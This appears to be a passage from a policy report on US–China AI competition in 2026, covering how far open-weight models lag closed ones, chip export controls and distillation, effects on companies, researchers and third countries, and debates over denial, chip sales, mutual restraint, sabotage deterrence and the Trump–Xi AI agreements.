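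On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Moonshot had launched the model on its own service 11 days earlier, and counting from that launch would make the lag 53 days. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

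Other measures mostly give longer lags. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on tests with private questions.

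| Measure | Period | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

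Developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better reflect what a customer would notice. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions.

A gap in points can change faster than these averages suggest. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that in October Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the open models' deficit on its separate Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By early December the deficit was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). These swings have made forecasts unreliable. In July, analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is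 sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated the trend and expected a frontier-level open model on December 3, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

Chinese models lagged less at release even as the gap in computing power grew, which does not look like a simple effect of chip controls. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Lambert was surprised that the closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their makers had.

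Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips and faces no export controls, yet its open model, Ergo, trails Moonshot's by three months. Amazon may care less about open models, but computing power clearly isn't the only thing that determines the lag.

Chinese developers might have done better without the controls, and distillation may explain some of what they achieved. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro counters the distillation explanation, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against copying. But Moonshot reportedly switched to other American models when OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access, according to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). K3.1 Pro also uses the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier,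 2026), so its success is little evidence of whether Moonshot has enough chips to train a new base model.

### Shortages and delays

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had trained it with less computation.

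Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI put a massive amount of computing power into research for its next generation of models, while his own team used most of its supply just to meet customers' demands. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years.

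Jensen Huang disagreed in May 2026, saying that China had "all the chips they need," according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He was arguing against export controls on his own products. The developers also had some reason to exaggerate, since they could blame a weak model on a shortage, but they were describing their own work, and several reported the same problem.

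The most specific evidence comes from people familiar with Moonshot and Zhipu whom Reuters interviewed in November 2026, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing its K3 model, according to a report by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). K4 might not arrive until mid-2027, according to the same article.

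A longer wait would matter even if Moonshot's next model were as close to the frontier at release as the last one. Because the lag grows by a day every day, its average over a release cycle is

average lag = lag at release + ½ × time between releases

With a lag of 64 days at release, the average lag is about 155 days (five months) over a six-month cycle and about 247 days (eight months) over a twelve-month cycle. The calculation excludes other Chinese developers, who might release something better in the meantime.

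Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it. The remote-access rule took effect only on November 19, so it is unlikely to have caused the original delay. One of the people Reuters interviewed partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new rule could push the release into 2027. The News International reports that DeepSeek's flagship model has also stalled.

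For now, then, the rule's effect on models is mostly a forecast by unnamed people. GLM-5.5's actual release date will test part of it.

### Did scarcity make training more efficient?

DeepSeek trained V3 so cheaply that many commentators credited the chip controls with forcing Chinese engineers to be inventive. If scarcity led engineers to develop a method, that method should suit the restricted chips and be less useful to companies with plenty of better chips.

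A 2025 DeepSeek paper explains that the company avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's links were slow. This common technique splits each layer's arithmetic across several chips, which must then exchange results constantly. Engineers with H100s, which have faster links, would have had less reason to avoid it.

The larger savings mostly came from methods developed elsewhere. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Google researchers had applied this design, called mixture of experts, to language models in 2017. Moonshot trains its models with a version of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, published in 2024. Moonshot found that Muon needed about half as much computation as the standard method. 佘 lists Moonshot's version among the innovations that the company credits for K3.

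Efficiency was also improving before computing power became scarce. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Most of this improvement came before the controls, and American companies did much of the work.

The shortage of American chips probably made Chinese developers try harder to save computation and adopt other people's ideas more quickly. Zhipu may be the latest example. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. By Zhipu's own account, a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Zhipu must have done this work before the remote-access rule took effect, but it had already been short of American chips for years.

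### Serving users

A developer can finish a good model and still lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it. DeepSeek stopped selling new credit for its API for almost three weeks in February 2025, after R1 made it famous. In January 2026, Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level. American companies also run short of chips, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits for heavy users in August 2025. Such limits are therefore weak evidence about the effects of export controls unless they are stricter or last longer in China, and nobody has published a careful comparison.

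The controls have had a clearer effect on where Chinese companies do their computing. In 2025 the largest companies trained models in Southeast Asia, where they could rent the best Nvidia chips, and ran many of their services at home. They may now do the reverse, according to SemiAnalysis's forecast in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A big training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, more than the new rule would allow in a single data center. It is much easier to serve customers from many small sites, provided the sites are not linked. The forecast also fits Beijing's preference for using imported chips in training.

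A developer short of chips can also release its model's weights, which lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. An American cloud company can legally serve Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on as many Nvidia chips as it likes. Moonshot reaches more users this way but earns less from them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5, and other hosts can try to undercut it.

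In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert expects companies to increasingly use open models for repetitive automated tasks. He also thinks closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A shortage of chips for serving users would then hinder research too, because a company that serves fewer people gets less feedback to train on.

### What American companies have lost

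In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion, 13% of its total. The company later said that the April 2025 ban on the H20 chip had cost it $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and would cost about $8 billion in the next. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Fox Business that by May 2026 its forecast included no revenue from China. Nvidia still sold some H200 chips there later that year.

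These sums overstate the damage somewhat, because Nvidia could not meet demand for advanced chips elsewhere and could use some of its factory capacity to supply those buyers. They also combine the effects of American and Chinese policy, since an American license no longer guaranteed a sale once Chinese officials were discouraging purchases.

Four economists tried to isolate the effect of controls in a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. They studied American companies whose Chinese customers had been placed on US control lists, and compared the companies' share prices with the prices predicted from market movements. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than predicted, a combined loss of about $130 billion. The suppliers also stopped dealing with Chinese customers that were not on any list. The study covers many industries and ends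 well before the disputes over the H200 and remote access.

The November 2026 rule also seems to be discouraging business that it allows. Small rentals to Chinese companies don't need a license, but *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply specialized AI cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese customers. Refusing all such companies is safer for a seller than checking how many chips each tenant uses.

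SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule allowed shipments already in transit to arrive until December 21, but Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues also describe operators trying to sell their Nvidia chips and banks pausing loans.

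Much of this business belongs to Asian operators, so the total does not measure American losses, and delayed contracts may still go ahead. Some of the data centers are already looking for American clients. The Business Times reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. A fall of only 7% suggests that other customers are using much of the capacity, though it may be too early to tell.

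### Researchers

The United States began restricting the entry of Chinese researchers before it restricted China's access to AI chips. Since 2020 it has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and it canceled more than 1,000 visas in the first few months. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers the next month.

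The Chinese government also limits travel by its own AI experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A year later, according to the Financial Times, authorities barred two founders of Manus from leaving the country while reviewing the company's sale to Meta.

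A growing share of top AI researchers works in China. MacroPolo, an American research group, looked at where researchers with papers at leading AI conferences worked. Among the top fifth, China's share rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, and the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Researchers submitted the 2022 papers before that October's chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused the shift. Better jobs and universities in China probably explain much of it.

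Fear of prosecution may have led some Chinese-born scientists to leave the United States. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to cases against university scientists. A Stanford research brief used the addresses on scientific papers to estimate that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States then rose by 75%. The estimate covers many fields, and part of the period overlaps with the pandemic.

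American visa policy has less influence over people who never planned to leave China. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, most of them only briefly.

American and Chinese researchers have kept working together more than one might expect. Wired found that 134 of the 4,497 papers at NeurIPS in 2024, and 141 of 5,290 in 2025, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That is about 3% in both years at one of the largest AI conferences. The count covers only published work, and the leading companies in both countries leave much of their research unpublished.

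### Other countries

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even to buyers with no Chinese customers, though qualifying American-owned companies are exempt. Data center industries in the five countries bear much of the cost of the rule, which their governments did not write. For example, an operator in Johor that built for Chinese tenants has to find tenants from elsewhere.

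Malaysia has the most at stake. In July 2025 it began requiring companies to notify the government before exporting American AI chips or shipping them onward. The Business Times reports that Malaysia is now preparing to alert data centers about companies on American blacklists. The New York Times had reported that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center.

Malaysia also tried to keep a Chinese option open. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips and DeepSeek's models. The government withdrew her remarks a day later, after American officials noticed them, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in the country. American and Chinese cloud companies nevertheless both operate there, each with its own hardware and software. Programs tuned for Nvidia chips need considerable work to run well on Ascend,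 so a Malaysian company that wants protection from both governments has to pay for two systems.

The United Arab Emirates chose the American side more openly. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE promised to tighten its rules against diversion and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home with American chips. That November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. In exchange for chips that the UAE's neighbors could not easily buy, the US government got new investment and a way to monitor the data centers.

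Access to closed models is harder to secure through such a bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's newest models offline, businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. France had already begun to reduce its exposure to such cutoffs. In January 2026 its government said it would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams in its offices by 2027, and its armed forces ministry signed an agreement to run models from the French developer Mistral on French infrastructure.

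Few countries have an AI developer like France's Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, which puts it out of reach for most governments. They recommend that those governments negotiate guaranteed access, run models on servers they control, share capacity with their neighbors and keep open-weight models in reserve.

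The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American limits on Chinese developers also affect the countries that rely on their models. A ministry that runs Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on its own servers can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But if Moonshot needs a year instead of six months to produce K4, the ministry has to wait longer for the new model.

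## The dispute over denying computing power as a strategy

Whether delays at Moonshot and Zhipu count as a success depends on what the chip controls are for. Some supporters want China as far behind as possible during a few decisive years. Others would rather keep Chinese companies buying American chips, but not the best ones. Some critics think the controls will end China's dependence on the United States, while others think the two governments should agree to restrain themselves.

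### Deny chips while the lead matters most

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced this strategy in September 2022, shortly before the first chip controls. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, according to Foreign Affairs. Previously, the country had sought only to stay a couple of generations ahead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of advanced chips. He added that even a temporary lead might become lasting if AI began to speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from these controls.

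This position assumes that chips are what Chinese developers lack most, that China cannot soon replace them, and that a lead in the next few years is worth more than one later. The best evidence for the first assumption is that several Chinese developers have named chips as their main constraint. The best evidence for the second is Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei may produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. The third is a prediction about AI that nobody can check yet.

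Chinese models have not clearly fallen further behind as the gap in computing power has grown. Supporters of denial can answer that smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation hid the effect. The remote-access rule of November 2026 will test that answer. If Chinese developers lose their rented chips and still trail by only a few months in 2028, computing power matters less than the strategy assumes.

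### Sell China older chips

Supporters of selling chips to China want its developers to depend on American technology, or to get "addicted" to it, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company stood to earn the revenue, made a similar argument. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, and each chip they buy from Nvidia is one that Huawei does not sell. The United States could also still cut them off later.

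Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. They have paid high unofficial prices for H200 servers and ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards. But the Chinese government can refuse to let them become dependent on Nvidia. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Almost a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His description omits the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending in October.

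The case for selling chips to China would fail if Huawei's output and Beijing's subsidies grew just as fast whether or not Nvidia could sell there. The original AI OVERWATCH Act proposed an intelligence assessment that would have examined almost exactly this question.

### Denial hastens substitutes

Huang also argues that a ban gives Huawei customers it could not have won on its own. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes the broader argument that targets adapt over time while the coalition enforcing the controls weakens, and cites Huawei's recovery after 2020. On this view, the United States is using up an advantage it could have kept, since Chinese engineers who have learned to make good chips will still know how if the controls end.

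Chinese officials also make a version of this argument. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in March 2025 that where there is a blockade, there will be a breakthrough. Yet China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the latest chip restrictions in November 2026. The government would have little reason to object if the controls helped China. Officials may believe that the controls hurt now but will help later, as this position predicts.

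The argument that denial pushes China to develop substitutes is weakest for chipmaking equipment and memory, which China still cannot make well. China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, so the controls explain only the faster pace since then. If Huawei's output is still about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, after six years of restrictions and heavy state funding, denial will not have produced a substitute soon enough to matter to people concerned mainly with this decade.

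### Mutual restraint

The American and Chinese governments can each hurt the other, so both might gain by promising not to. In *Viewing Sino–U.S. Offensive and Defensive Dynamics in Computing Power*, Zerong Sun argues that American power over chips and Chinese power over minerals produce a fragile stability in the short term. Sun expects that repeatedly using these powers will damage the whole technological system, and calls for a kind of arms control to set minimum limits.

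Official Chinese statements are less specific. In June 2026, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, rejected an "AI Iron Curtain" and called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation (Tian, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). A center at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In the United States, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports official talks, a narrower aim than giving up chip controls, because a dangerous model built in any country can cause harm anywhere.

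The trade truce is the best evidence that restraint is possible, since it has survived for more than a year. Yet both governments have added controls outside its terms, and American officials said in September that Chinese rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The proposal is also unbalanced, because China would gain chips it cannot make, while the United States would mostly get back minerals it used to buy freely. If either government used a period of restraint to end its dependence and then resumed its controls, the other would have been better off refusing the proposal.

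### A break-even example

Much of the disagreement between supporters of selling and supporters of a cutoff is about time. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

Suppose cutting off chip sales to China gives the United States an advantage worth 10 points a year until China develops a good substitute after four years. If the United States keeps selling, China takes ten years to develop the substitute. In each of those years, the United States gains 9 points from its leverage but loses 4 because the chips strengthen China, for a net advantage of 5.

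cutoff: 10 × 4 = 40

continued sale: (9 − 4) × 10 = 50

In this case, selling computing power to China is better than cutting it off. A year of selling is worth half as much as a year of the cutoff, so selling has to keep China dependent for twice as long, or eight years, to break even. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cutoff | Continued sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep China dependent for ten years | 40 | 50 |
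| Sales keep China dependent for only six years | 40 | 30 |
| Ten years, but each year counts 20% less than the one before | 29.5 | 22.3 |

If every year counts equally, whether the United States should cut off chip sales depends on how much longer China would stay dependent if it could buy American chips. The evidence so far favors a cutoff, because it suggests that sales prolong dependence only slightly when Beijing limits imports to protect its own chipmakers.

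The third row shows why arguments about lasting leverage rarely persuade people who expect the next few years to be decisive. With a 20% discount, even endless sales would be worth only 25 points, so a cutoff would be the better choice however long China stayed dependent. Someone who expects AI to matter more each year should instead value late leverage highly.

The 9 points for leverage may also be too high. Leverage has value only if the United States is prepared to stop selling, and once it stops, China has the same reason to build a substitute as it would have had under an immediate cutoff.

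### When a security control has a price

A government can use a chip control to deny computing power to a rival or to win concessions from it, but the two uses require opposite promises. Denial works best when everyone expects the control to last, while bargaining works only if the rival believes that a concession would get the control lifted.

The Trump administration has used chip controls for both security and bargaining. It restricted the H20 on security grounds in April 2025, then promised licenses as part of a deal that also covered rare-earth magnets, and later arranged to take a share of the revenue. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed Chinese promises on minerals, fentanyl ingredients and ending retaliation against American chip companies. According to CFR's *Beyond Taiwan*, Reuters reported soon after the two countries'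 leaders met in May 2026 that Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten large Chinese companies. The timing gives other governments reason to suspect that the sales were part of a bargain, though it does not prove it.

China learns from such trades that it can use mineral controls to gain access to chips. Allies may also become less willing to cooperate. If Washington asks the Dutch government to stop ASML from repairing machines in China, Dutch officials can reasonably wonder whether Nvidia will be allowed to sell chips there next year for a fee. Taking 25% of each sale also gives the US government a financial reason to approve more sales.

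The administration can answer that closed car factories also harm national security, so trading a weak chip for magnets may have been sensible. It also issued the remote-access rule two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, which suggests it will not trade every control. The 18-month ban on Blackwell sales in the final defense bill would be a more credible commitment, because a president could not trade it away without Congress.

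China has the same problem. It describes its mineral controls as measures for security and non-proliferation, then suspends them in trade talks.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies coordinated technology controls against the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which existed from 1949 to 1994. Its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods. COCOM had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists itself.

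COCOM probably slowed the Soviet military. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But by the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were stealing foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that this theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon had an interest in stressing the leaks because it wanted stricter controls.

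Companies in allied countries also broke the rules. Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment, which a shipyard in Leningrad used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar machines.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws warnings from this history. COCOM's lists grew until the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Members requested thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s. American presidents tightened and loosened controls to punish or reward Soviet behavior, and companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy.

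According to the study, controls on China will probably be harder to maintain than those on the Soviet Union were, mainly because China uses foreign technology much more effectively. Soviet factories often could not copy the technology they obtained or spread it to other factories. Managers at one chemical plant had British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and make three counterclockwise turns. Chinese companies compete for customers and improve on what they buy. China is also a far larger market for companies in US-allied countries than the Soviet Union was, and it can retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

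The comparison understates the strength of today's controls in two respects, though. The Soviet Union could make Japanese and French toolmakers compete for its business, but only ASML makes EUV machines. And a smuggled milling machine could make quiet propellers for many years, while a smuggled AI chip is outdated in a few, so China has to keep smuggling to keep up. The precedent is therefore more useful for predicting quarrels among allies than how well the controls will work against China.

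### Do mutual chokepoints prevent escalation?

In autumn 2025, China responded to the American rule on subsidiaries with its widest controls on mineral exports, and Trump threatened new tariffs. The two sides reached a truce within three weeks, once each had seen how much damage the other could do.

In November 2026 the two countries avoided a repeat. China threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, but about a week later it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. Beijing may have feared American retaliation, or it may have hoped to win Trump over. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions inside Trump's administration and had reason to protect their relationship with him.

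The threat of a mineral cutoff has not stopped the United States from gradually tightening its chip controls. It may have discouraged larger restrictions, but nobody can observe measures that officials decided against. The balance could also become less stable as other countries build refineries and China makes more chips. Each chokepoint would then provide less leverage, and a government that expects to lose one has a reason to use it early.

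### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to threaten each other's AI projects directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

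Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that tries to build it first may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run or, as a last resort, by attacking data centers. If every government expects this, none will try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, and they want to make it safer. They propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

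The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses:

- A missile launch is obvious, but a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.
- Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM would require a government to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power that has attacked nobody.
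- Developers save copies of a model during training, so sabotage may cost them only days or weeks. Destroying the chips would delay them longer, but it would be an act of war.
- A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide and scatter its data centers, which is the opposite of the openness the proposal needs.

MAIM also fits badly with a strategy of denying China chips. A country that expects to fall permanently behind has more reason to sabotage the leader than one that can keep up, and less to lose if the leader sabotages its data centers in return. Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities shows that China might be able to disrupt the power supply of some data centers. But there is no public evidence that either government has sabotaged the other's AI development, or that fear of sabotage has slowed any project.

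### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

The two leaders met three times in 2026 before December, and each meeting produced something on AI:

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold government talks |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | A shared position that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI |

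After the May meeting, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors," according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China announced the government talks before the United States issued any similar statement. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

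In September the two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the dialogue and the incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was that the White House used "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent later said that officials also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nearly two months after the governments announced the channel, nobody had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

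Describing the military agreement in a television interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," according to AsiaOne. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be hard to verify because neither country can see whether an officer approved the other's attack. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

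### Rivalry and safety

Competition with China has given American leaders a reason to avoid new limits on AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's language was more cautious, but both leaders rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

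It is less clear that the rivalry has made AI advance faster. American developers also compete with one another for customers and investors, and would probably hurry even if China had no AI industry. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing development as a precaution. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The rivalry did not prevent these slowdowns, but it may limit how long they last.

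The two governments have kept talking about safety despite their rivalry. They agreed on the incident channel while disputing chips and minerals, and met in Shenzhen days after the United States restricted rented computing power. So far, they have agreed mostly on measures that do not require either side to give up any capability. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes stronger joint action very difficult.

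The talks also depend on the trade relationship. Chinese and US officials held an AI dialogue in September during their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). If the truce collapses in January, the two governments could lose their regular meetings on AI when a new round of controls makes a misunderstanding more likely.
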